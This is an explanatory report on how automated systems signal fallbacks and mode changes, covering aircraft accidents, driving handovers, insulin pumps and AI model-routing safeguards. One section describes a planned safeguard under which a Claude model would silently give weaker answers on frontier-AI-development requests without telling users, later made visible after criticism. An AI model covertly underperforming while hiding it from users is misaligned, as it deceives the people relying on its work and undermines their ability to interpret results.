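Boeing described MCAS to airlines within two weeks of the crash, but telling pilots about the function did not make it safe. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered it again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the procedure advised, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They then appear, from the flight data, to have restored power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. When the FAA let the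 MAX fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training and new software that compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires makers of large airliners to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that operates a safety-critical function, or changes the aircraft's path or speed, without a command from the crew. The FAA must ensure that the manuals describe how such a system works and what to do when it fails, so a manufacturer can no longer leave one out because it will rarely act. The Act also directs the FAA to have manufacturers use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant design changes.

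### Claude Fable 5: a safeguard users could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post listed three areas in which classifiers would hand a request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs".

Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and protections. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems used to train the largest language models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and would not tell the user it was doing so. The possible methods were changing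 the text of the request, adjusting the model's internal signals while it worked, and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic had therefore told anyone who read that far into the card that the safeguard existed, and roughly what it covered and how it worked. But it planned never to tell users when the safeguard had acted.

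Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that objections spread within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". By 10 June, Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change in a note dated 11 June. Anthropic's apps now visibly route flagged requests to an Opus model, and the API handles them like any other classifier refusal.

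Some news coverage misdescribed the hidden safeguard. WinBuzzer (2026) confused it with the visible ones, calling it a measure against distillation, although the original card listed distillation, along with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among the areas where users would see the intervention. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* still presented the withdrawn version as current on 27 November 2026. An operator who relied on either article would have recorded the safeguard incorrectly in the inventory, so the provider's own document and its list of changes are worth checking.

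### The argument for an invisible safeguard

Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. It restricted the work because it feared speeding up rival developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a contractual ban mainly restrains companies that intend to obey it.

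Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be made robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one could be targeted more narrowly, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

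Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) helps explain the link between visibility and false positives. It describes cybersecurity classifiers that Anthropic deliberately sets to block some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", someone who gets slightly past the boundary still has not reached anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that it would block more legitimate work. If nobody can see where the boundary is, the provider may need a smaller margin and can block fewer harmless requests.

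That is a serious argument, because false positives harm users. A biologist whose questions go to a weaker model every day might well prefer a hidden safeguard that almost never affects her. Users caught by the hidden safeguard by mistake also still got an answer from Fable 5, though perhaps a worse one.

It is less clear why the argument should apply only to AI development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, asks why Anthropic did not also hide its safeguards against cyberattacks, if hidden safeguards are harder to defeat and cyberattacks are the more serious danger. Anthropic may have kept those safeguards visible because it wanted them to cover far more requests than the hidden ones. The visible classifiers, including those for cyberattacks, acted in up to 5% of sessions, and silently giving worse answers that often could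 have made the product useless to many honest customers.

### The argument against it

The critics' most practical objection was that users could no longer interpret a bad result. A researcher who gets weak code from a model normally concludes that the task is hard, the prompt was poor or the model isn't good enough. A hidden safeguard adds a fourth possible explanation, which the researcher has no way to check. An evaluator comparing models has a similar problem, because the score may measure the safeguard instead of the model.

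An example with invented failure rates shows how often users could wrongly suspect a safeguard. Suppose that 15% of ordinary answers and 60% of deliberately weakened ones are poor. In a million requests, a safeguard that affects 0.03% weakens 300 answers, of which 180 are poor. About 150,000 ordinary answers are also poor, so a typical user who blames the safeguard for a poor answer is right about once in 830 times.

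For the few organisations that the safeguard targets, it is a much more likely cause of poor answers. If every organisation sends the same amount of traffic and all the weakened answers go to 0.1% of them, the safeguard weakens 30% of the answers those organisations get. When one of them gets a poor answer, there is a 63% chance that the safeguard caused it. Without a notice, users cannot tell whether the safeguard targets them.

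When a safety layer acts silently, users also lose the chance to go elsewhere. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov argues that people can recover from a visible false positive because they see the block and find another way to do the work. If the false positive is silent, they may build on the weakened answer for weeks. A classifier could easily confuse training a frontier model with training a small one for a company's own product, because both use the same techniques.

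When a safeguard is silent, the provider also loses a source of correction, because users cannot report errors they cannot see. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that complaints about false positives had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers. Without such complaints, the safeguard could grow broader without anyone outside the company noticing. Faults in the safeguard would be equally hard to report. Anthropic's system card records that early prototypes caused "repeated reasoning failures" in the model. Anthropic reports that the launched version did not increase the model's apparent distress, which was the sign it tracked, but users could not have recognised the failures if they had returned.

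The essay's author and several friends who work on AI safety could not tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, and hesitated to use the model at all. The 0.03% estimate does not count people who avoid the model, because they send no traffic. The author also objects that a small group inside one company had decided who could use the best tool for AI research. Making the safeguard visible does not answer that objection, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

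Events after the reversal give some support to both sides. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives, and one commenter on the essay soon reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published paper. The answer was good enough that the commenter noticed the switch only because of the notice. But by September, Anthropic's developer documentation listed the category for competing AI models among those with few false positives. The evidence is thin because the company published no rates, but it suggests that the drawback of visibility was mostly temporary.

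The loss of trust may last longer. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reports that when some users accused Claude of sabotaging their work in November 2026, Anthropic denied it but had to acknowledge what it had done in June. It also reports that Anthropic used training to limit some of the abilities of its newer Fable 5.2 that could speed up AI development. A limit of this kind is always present, so the provider can't tell users when it activates. The provider can tell them that the limit exists and what it covers, but test results for the affected tasks would help them more.

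### ChatGPT's routing: disclosure on request

In September 2025, OpenAI took a middle course between saying nothing and notifying users. Early that month, it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Late in the month, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some answers were coming from another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

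Someone who has just written about a bereavement may not want an automatic banner announcing that the system has classed the message as sensitive. Disclosure on request avoids this, but it helps only people who already suspect a change. The Royal Majesty's officers could have checked their position against Loran-C at any time, but did not because nothing seemed wrong. If the system can switch with each message, a careful user would also have to keep asking.

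The table compares what people using each system could learn. None of the providers published an exact threshold.

| System | Existence | Coverage | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS, before the Lion Air crash | Not explained | Not explained | No notice | Not explained |
| Fable 5's AI-development safeguard, at launch | In the system card only | Outline with examples | Never | In general terms |
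| The same safeguard, after the change | Yes | Outline with examples | Every time | A named substitute model or a refusal |
| ChatGPT's routing, September 2025 | Yes | Sensitive and emotional topics | If the user asked | The name of the active model |

Disclosure on request works even less well for developers, because software that handles thousands of answers needs the information in each reply. Rerouted requests in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, also caused a dispute in early 2026.

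### Verified access as a middle course

A provider can also run a *verified-access programme*, in which it relaxes some safeguards for people or organisations that show a legitimate need. Everyone else gets the stricter version and visible notices. The provider can then keep its thresholds secret without regularly blocking users such as security firms and vaccine laboratories.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and as Mythos, with more permissive ones. It first released Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access through two verification programmes.

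Accurate classifiers still matter when verification is available, because most users will never apply for it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks prevented no harm, and better classifiers helped users who had no institution to vouch for them.

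These programmes remove a safeguard for trusted users but do not necessarily explain it to them. A compromise on disclosure would be to tell only verified users each time a hidden safeguard acts, an idea raised in a Fable 5 transcript quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. That would let a hospital or university interpret its results without alerting anonymous attackers.

Verifying operators would probably work better for biology than for AI development, because a laboratory can document its purpose and biosafety arrangements, while a rival developer can look much like any other technology company. Students, independent researchers and small firms would find it hardest to prove who they are, so a visible safeguard with a way to report mistakes is still better protection for them.

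### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties to inform the people who run some AI systems. The Act uses "operator" differently from this report, to cover every company in the supply chain, including the provider. Its term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system for work is *deployer*.

The duties below apply to *high-risk* systems. These include systems used for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in certain products that need independent safety checks under EU law. Cars, ships and aircraft largely fall under their own sectors' rules.

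- **Article 13** requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its capabilities, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances that affect its accuracy. They must also describe the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
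- **Article 15** requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions. They may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

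None of these articles mentions safety classifiers or requires a notice each time a fallback acts. Still, a provider would struggle to reconcile them with a silent switch to a weaker model. Article 13 covers foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy, and the switch is one of these. Article 14 requires that supervisors be able to detect unexpected performance, which they can hardly do if they cannot see the switch. No court has tested this interpretation. The articles do not appear to require disclosure of an exact threshold, as long as deployers can interpret the output without it.

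The US aviation law explicitly requires the manual to describe systems that act without a command. The EU's rules cover many more kinds of system but leave the provider to work out which hidden safety layers matter.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

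Even then, many language-model services will remain outside these four articles, because a powerful model does not by itself make a general coding assistant a high-risk system. Since August 2025, Article 53 has separately required providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations. It does not mention hidden safeguards either.

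A developer who needs firmer assurance can ask for it in the contract. The most useful terms would require the provider to state whether any layer can alter an answer without notice, mark every reply that a layer has affected, and warn of changes to the layers in advance. A provider may have good security reasons for refusing to disclose its thresholds, but it should at least be able to say whether silent interventions exist.

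## Showing operators that the system has changed mode

A provider that tells operators when a safety layer acts still has to make the message noticeable and useful. The Royal Majesty's receiver signalled its switch to dead reckoning with only one chirp and two small abbreviations, in a different room from the people who needed to notice them.

### The choices a designer makes

Designers choose where a signal appears and how long it lasts. A short sound can reach an operator who is looking elsewhere, but it leaves nothing to check later. The operator can check a permanent label at any time, though people can easily stop noticing it. Explaining why the mode changed helps the operator decide what to do next, but it makes the message slower to read, and some reasons would help attackers.

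Designers also choose whether the system switches modes by itself or waits for the operator. An automatic switch keeps the work going, but the operator may rely on a mode they did not choose. Waiting makes the change hard to miss, but it stops the work. An aircraft cannot stop in this way, and office users would find the interruption annoying.

A reasonable test for announcing a change is whether the operator would do anything differently after learning of it. If a car switches from one camera to an identical spare, a log entry for the mechanic is probably enough. But a developer needs to know when a service switches to a weaker model, because they may want to check the answer again.

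### Why pilots overlook the mode display

Airliners have displayed their modes for decades, so they offer a good test of whether a permanent label works. A strip at the top of each pilot's main display, the *flight mode annunciator*, shows the active modes as short codes. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes an estimate by Boeing researchers that a typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical path. The researchers also found that some pilots wrongly assumed every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan. A pilot with that belief could read the code correctly and still be wrong about which altitude the aircraft is targeting.

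Nadine Sarter, Randy Mumaw of Boeing and Christopher Wickens used eye tracking to study how pilots monitor these displays. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the study's design and was written as the analysis was beginning. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They used real airline checklists, received instructions from an air traffic controller, and flew with an experimenter acting as the other pilot. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and tested their mental models afterwards.

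Several events during the flight changed the automation's mode or required the pilot to change it. For example, a new altitude limit after take-off took the aircraft out of its vertical navigation mode, and the pilot had to restore that mode. The researchers also showed a false mode on the annunciator three times, twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilot noticed.

The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode display. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, or notice that the automation had changed mode by itself. At other times they read the mode display but did not work out how the new mode would affect the aircraft's path. The researchers attributed these lapses partly to automation whose state was hard to observe and partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

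An experimenter sat in the other seat, so the pilots had no real colleague to catch a missed change, and a normal crew might do better. But an experiment published in 2006 had also found that crews relied little on the annunciator and kept track of the autopilot in other ways.

These habits are understandable, because a pilot can judge from speed and altitude whether the flight is going well now, while the mode mostly indicates what the aircraft will do next. When the two agree, as they usually do, the mode seems to add nothing. Language-model users probably also judge the answer and skip the label above it, though this is an inference from pilots, whose work is very different.

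A larger label would solve only part of the problem. Mumaw and Billman warn in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can look at an indication without understanding it, and can be aware of information they did not look at directly. A provider that tests a new notice by tracking users' eyes would therefore still need to ask them what they think it means.

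### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. On the A330, computers turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the wing and tail surfaces, following a set of rules called a *control law*. In *normal law*, the computers stop the pilot from tilting the aircraft too far or flying it dangerously fast. They also prevent a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. In *alternate law*, some of these protections disappear, and a stall warning replaces stall protection.

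The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, reconstructs the flight. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers rejected the conflicting readings and switched the aircraft to a form of alternate law without stall protection.

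The pilot flying took the controls and raised the nose. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague called out "we've lost the speeds" and then announced the mode change with the words "alternate law protections". The BEA thinks the pilot flying may still not have understood what the change meant, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds from 2:10:51, but neither pilot mentioned it. The airspeed displays had recovered within about a minute of failing, but by then the aircraft was stalling. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone aboard died.

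| What had changed | What the crew could see or hear | What made it hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| The computers had rejected the airspeed readings | Messages about the autopilot, automatic thrust and alternate law | No message gave the rejected readings as the cause |
| Stall protection had gone | A message that protections were lost, a small red flag and amber crosses | Some protections remained, and the message did not separate them |
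| The aircraft was close to a stall | A spoken warning, then vibration | The speed limits had vanished from the display, so nothing on it confirmed the warning |
| The steering guidance had changed mode | Green crossbars that disappeared and returned | Only the annunciator showed the new mode |
| The stall had become much deeper | The stall warning stopped | Silence suggested that the danger had passed |

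The message screen had room for seven lines. Messages kept replacing one another as their priorities changed, and any that did not fit stayed hidden until the crew cleared the ones above. The crew learned the effects of the fault one at a time and had to work out the cause themselves.

The green crossbars, known as the *flight director*, show a pilot how to steer to follow the selected path. They disappeared when the computers lost reliable speed readings, but came back automatically whenever enough readings agreed. This happened four times in about 40 seconds. Before the fault, the bars had guided the pilot to hold the cruising altitude. From 2:10:26 they guided him to climb at 6,000 feet a minute, roughly the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing, and from 2:10:42 at 1,400. The BEA suggests that he may have followed them believing they would keep him at cruising level.

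The flight director's crossbars came back on their own, but the autopilot and automatic thrust stayed off until someone pressed a button. The BEA questioned whether the crossbars should return automatically, because their reappearance made them look trustworthy. The crew's procedure for unreliable airspeed included switching the flight director off, but neither pilot called for the procedure.

The stall warning became misleading late in the flight. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid, and the warning stopped. If the pilot then lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by pulling the nose up, which stopped the warning again.

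These displays were only part of the cause. The BEA also cited the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude and the breakdown of teamwork after the autopilot disconnected. Crews on earlier flights had lost their airspeed readings too. Some had not applied the procedure and some had taken stall warnings to be false, but they had stayed close to their intended paths. The displays could evidently mislead other crews without making a crash inevitable.

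The BEA set out the conditions under which designers can expect a crew to respond well. The signs of a problem must be credible and stand out enough to draw the crew away from other work. The crew must be able to identify the problem or the right procedure quickly, and must have practised any immediate actions. No other signal should suggest a different action. Designers may overlook this last condition, because adding a good warning does not correct a misleading display beside it.

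### Asking the driver to take over

A system can give an operator more time if it detects a problem early. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant supervision. When such a system has to hand back control, it must keep driving while it asks the driver to take over. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds.

If the driver does not respond, the car begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, in which it slows down and stops with its hazard lights on. It normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but after a severe failure it may start at once.

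Under the regulation, the driver gets the first chance to act, but the car switches automatically if the driver does not respond. This works only if the car detects the problem early enough. At 60 km/h, the car covers about 167 metres in ten seconds, so if it detects a hazard only 50 metres ahead, there is no time for an orderly handover.

### Failures with no warning

In a *silent failure*, the system does not detect its mistake, so it has no mode change to show. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) describes a simulator experiment with such a failure. While overtaking on a two-lane road, the car fails to detect a motorcyclist and steers across the rider's path. It hits the rider unless the driver intervenes.

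A possible remedy is to show continuously what the car has detected and what it plans to do, so that the driver can spot the mismatch. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 people in a moving-base simulator. All had held a licence for at least two years and owned or were familiar with a car that had driver assistance. Each drove either by day or by night with one of four displays projected onto the road view, so 12 people used each display:

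- no extra information
- coloured boxes around the vehicles, people and signs that the car had detected
- a green line showing the car's path for the next three to five seconds
- both the boxes and the line

Each driver met six silent failures in one drive. Three involved a hazard that was visible from the start, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three involved a hazard that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. The car gave no alarm, and the only clues in the display were a missing box or a green line that ran into the hazard.

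The simulator counted a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond 10% of its travel. After each event, drivers answered questionnaires on situation awareness, trust and perceived safety. The researchers also recorded brain activity and muscle tension.

Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the events the researchers counted. They did so 1.1 seconds before they would have collided, on average, far less than the ten seconds Regulation 157 allows for a planned handover. But the researchers counted only 218 of the 288 events that 48 drivers with six failures each should have produced.

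The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Lighting and hazard visibility mattered far more. The odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones. Drivers also took over about 0.6 seconds later at night, and about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible.

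The displays did affect what drivers reported. The table compares each display with no display. Awareness scores had a maximum of 7, and trust scores ranged from 0 to 91. The last two columns come from a *path analysis*, which is meant to separate a display's direct effect on takeovers from any effect it has by raising awareness. Those figures are meaningful only relative to one another.

| Display | Awareness score | Trust score | Direct effect on takeover | Effect through awareness |
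|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | +0.61 | No significant change | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.43 |
| Line | No significant change | +15.5 | −0.34 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Both | No significant change | +20.8 | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.21 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped drivers take over by making them more aware of the situation. The two effects for each display suggest a more modest conclusion, because they add up to 0.44 for the boxes and 0.19 for the combination, but almost zero for the line.

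The timing of the questionnaires is a bigger problem. Drivers rated their awareness after they had taken over or failed to, so a driver who had just avoided a pedestrian had good reason to report being aware of her. Awareness may have helped drivers succeed, but success may also have raised their awareness scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

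The study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers estimated that it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. On the other hand, the drivers had practised with one silent failure and then met six more in a short drive, so they were probably more alert than ordinary commuters. The paper is also inconsistent about night driving, because its discussion describes awareness as higher at night but its results show it slightly lower.

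The most worrying result is that drivers who saw the car's planned path trusted it more, even though the path was wrong in the events that mattered. As in Rismani and colleagues' experiment with a writing assistant, more information did not clearly improve performance. Wang and colleagues cite more encouraging research. In one study, projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers in silent failures, and in work on ordinary takeover requests, more transparent displays improved awareness.

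The boxes look more promising than the line as a display design because they let drivers compare what the car has detected with what they can see. A language-model service could do something similar by listing the files and search results the model actually read. A user who expected five documents and saw four might notice the omission, even if the service had registered no fault. This is an inference, and both readers and drivers find it hard to notice that something is missing.

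### When a system changes mode too often

Early automated insulin pumps repeatedly required users to take over from the automation. In a *hybrid closed-loop* pump, a sensor measures glucose under the skin and the pump adjusts the background supply of insulin, but the user still has to enter meals. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G was the first on the market. When its automatic mode could not continue, the pump returned to preset background doses and the user had to make the adjustments.

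In a study of 58 people who had used the pump for three months, the pump left automatic mode about four times a week. About one exit in six had no recorded explanation. Of the rest, sensor problems caused 39%, high glucose 23%, users switching the mode off 16%, and the pump reaching its maximum or minimum insulin delivery 13%. Even so, the pumps were in automatic mode 85% of the time.

In a one-year study of 79 patients aged 9 to 61, at least 28% had stopped using automatic mode by three months, and 33% were not using it at 12 months. Of the 26 people not using it at 12 months, 16 cited problems with the sensor, three cited difficulty getting supplies, and three cited fear of low blood sugar.

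Younger users had similar trouble. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports that only about half were still using automatic mode after six months, and that 30% had abandoned the system. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) describes a clinic where 16 of 83 patients aged 6 to 25 (19%) stopped within months. They complained mainly that the pump needed too many calibrations with fingerstick blood tests and kept forcing them out of automatic mode.

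These figures do not isolate the effect of notices, because users were reacting to the alerts, the finger-pricking and the loss of automatic control all at once. Leaving automatic control silently would also have been far more dangerous than doing so with an irritating alert. Designers should probably reduce unnecessary mode changes before they reduce announcements.

Later pumps seem to do better. *Advanced hybrid closed loop therapy versus conventional treatment in adults*, a flyer from the manufacturer, MiniMed, reports that trial participants with the newer 780G spent 95.8% of the time in automatic mode. A manufacturer's figure from a trial with adults is not directly comparable with everyday use by teenagers, but it suggests that frequent exits were partly due to the early design.

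Frequent alerts can also make operators trust a warning less. Two brief stall warnings sounded on flight 447 just after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA notes that such short warnings can occur in turbulence without much danger, and that pilots may learn from them to doubt a real one. A security consultant whose harmless requests keep triggering a classifier may learn to dismiss its notices in the same way.

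### How the Claude applications announce a switch

Anthropic's chat and coding applications combine most of these design choices. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a classifier flags a request as potentially risky cybersecurity work, the application normally sends it to the less capable Opus 4.8. The application can also send certain biology and AI-development requests from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5.

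When the system switches models, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The *model picker*, the menu for choosing a model, then stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it. Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings, in which case the conversation pauses instead.

The notice appears in the conversation, which is a clear improvement on a chirp in another room. It probably works best when someone is waiting for the answer. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, uses the same design, but a person may leave an agent working there for an hour and return to find the notice far up the screen. A summary at the end of the job that lists any switches would be easier to find.

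Anthropic says the notice tells users that the model switched, but does not promise that it identifies the text that caused the switch. That text may not be the user's own, because the classifiers also check files, web search results, material from connected services and the application's memory of earlier conversations. A user who asked an innocent question about a flagged file could spend a long time rewording the question.

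Flight 447's message screen had a similar weakness because it listed effects but not their cause. A better notice might give the classifier's category and whether it reacted to the message, a file or a search result. It could also state plainly that the new model is less capable, since a newcomer learns little more from the name "Opus 4.8" than the pilot flying learned from "alternate law". The notice could include all of this without revealing the classifier's threshold.

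A label attached to an answer lasts longer than a notice, so a user can check it later. Evidence from pilots suggests that many people will not look at the label unless something seems wrong, so it works better as a record than as a warning. The label is lost if the user copies only the answer's text into a report.

The model picker shows which model will answer next, and the application does not change it back automatically. This avoids the problem with the flight director, which could return on its own in a different mode. It is also easier to follow than sticky routing in the API, where the original model can return without any marker.

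The drawback is that harmless questions later in the conversation also go to the weaker model. Suppose a classifier flags the third of 20 requests in a conversation. If the user doesn't change the model in the picker, the weaker model writes the last 18 answers after a single notice. If the application instead returned to the stronger model after each answer, and the flagged text triggered the classifier again on every request, the user could see 18 notices. If the text did not trigger it again, the stronger model would write 17 of those 18 answers.

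As with the API, a flagged request left in the conversation can trigger the classifier again, though Anthropic says editing it often helps. Staying on the weaker model therefore spares users some of the repeated mode changes that annoyed people with insulin pumps. But people use the model picker mainly to choose a model, and many may not check it again. A short reminder when the user changes the subject could help without adding a notice to every answer.

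The pause setting makes a change of mode almost impossible to miss. With automatic switching off, the user can edit the message and try again, or send the same message to a less capable model. But automatic switching is on by default, so the people who benefit from pausing are mostly those who already know about the fallback and have found the setting.

A rough calculation shows when pausing is worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that the weaker model's answer is poor enough to matter, *m* the chance that the user misses the notice, *L* the time lost by relying on a poor answer, and *P* the time lost by pausing. Pausing costs less time when

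*q* × *m* × *L* > *P*.

Suppose that *q* is 20%, *m* is 50% and a poor answer wastes two hours. An automatic switch wastes 12 minutes on average. A user at the keyboard might lose only one minute to a pause, so pausing is better. If an agent is working overnight and the pause lasts eight hours, switching is much better. For a quick question where a poor answer wastes only five minutes, an automatic switch wastes about 30 seconds on average, which is slightly better than a one-minute pause. These numbers are invented and the formula counts only lost time, not other harms, but the examples show that one setting is unlikely to suit every task.

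As a compromise based on Regulation 157, the application could ask the user, wait a few minutes, and then switch to the weaker model if nobody answers. A person at the keyboard would get to choose, and an overnight job would still finish. If nobody answered, the finished work would need a clear note of which parts the weaker model produced, because the user would have missed both the question and the switch.

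## Preparing operators for faults and testing whether they cope

An operator can notice that a fallback has taken over, know what it is and still respond badly. On Air France 447, one co-pilot named the new control law aloud, but neither co-pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startled pilots can discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

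Practice makes this less likely, but operators get very little of it when automation is reliable. If a company's fallback fails once a month and 12 engineers take turns on call, each engineer deals with the fault about once a year. If the provider makes the fallback ten times as reliable, each will deal with it about once a decade, and many will change jobs before then.

A study of 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator suggests that experience with unusual situations may help pilots react faster. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, test pilots reacted after 23 seconds on average and airline pilots after 43. Air forces and manufacturers also choose test pilots for their skill, so experience may not explain the whole gap.

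### More automation, harder breakdowns

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether people cope worse with a breakdown when the automation had been doing more of the work. The researchers called this pattern the "lumberjack" effect, because taller trees fall farther. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes on later stages of a task, such as choosing an action instead of only displaying information, or if it leaves the person less say at the same stage.

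The researchers measured the effect with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. A value of −1 would mean every increase in automation went with a worse result.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

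The results support the lumberjack effect, but tau measures how consistently performance fell, not by how much. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that more automation made them harder to handle.

The effect looked much stronger in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, with a tau of −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments in this comparison measured that performance, so new data could easily change the figure. The researchers recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious.

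Later critics questioned how far such results apply outside the laboratory. David Kaber, a co-author of several of the experiments, raised concerns about inconsistent results and whether the idea helps designers. Wickens, who had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that changes to the model could address some of these concerns. Other researchers argued that complex systems are essentially unpredictable, so designers should draw principles from studying them directly instead of extrapolating from simple ones.

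The critics have a point, because most of the experiments used students and only three used experts. In all nine experiments on breakdowns, the automation also stopped completely and people took over by hand. Few developers could take over from a language model in that way, and a fallback usually keeps the service running in a weaker form. The closest parallel is probably an engineer whose AI agent repairs faults without asking. That engineer gets less practice at choosing repairs than one whose agent only points out the faults. This inference gives a company a reason to test its own staff, but no estimate of how badly they will do.

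### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

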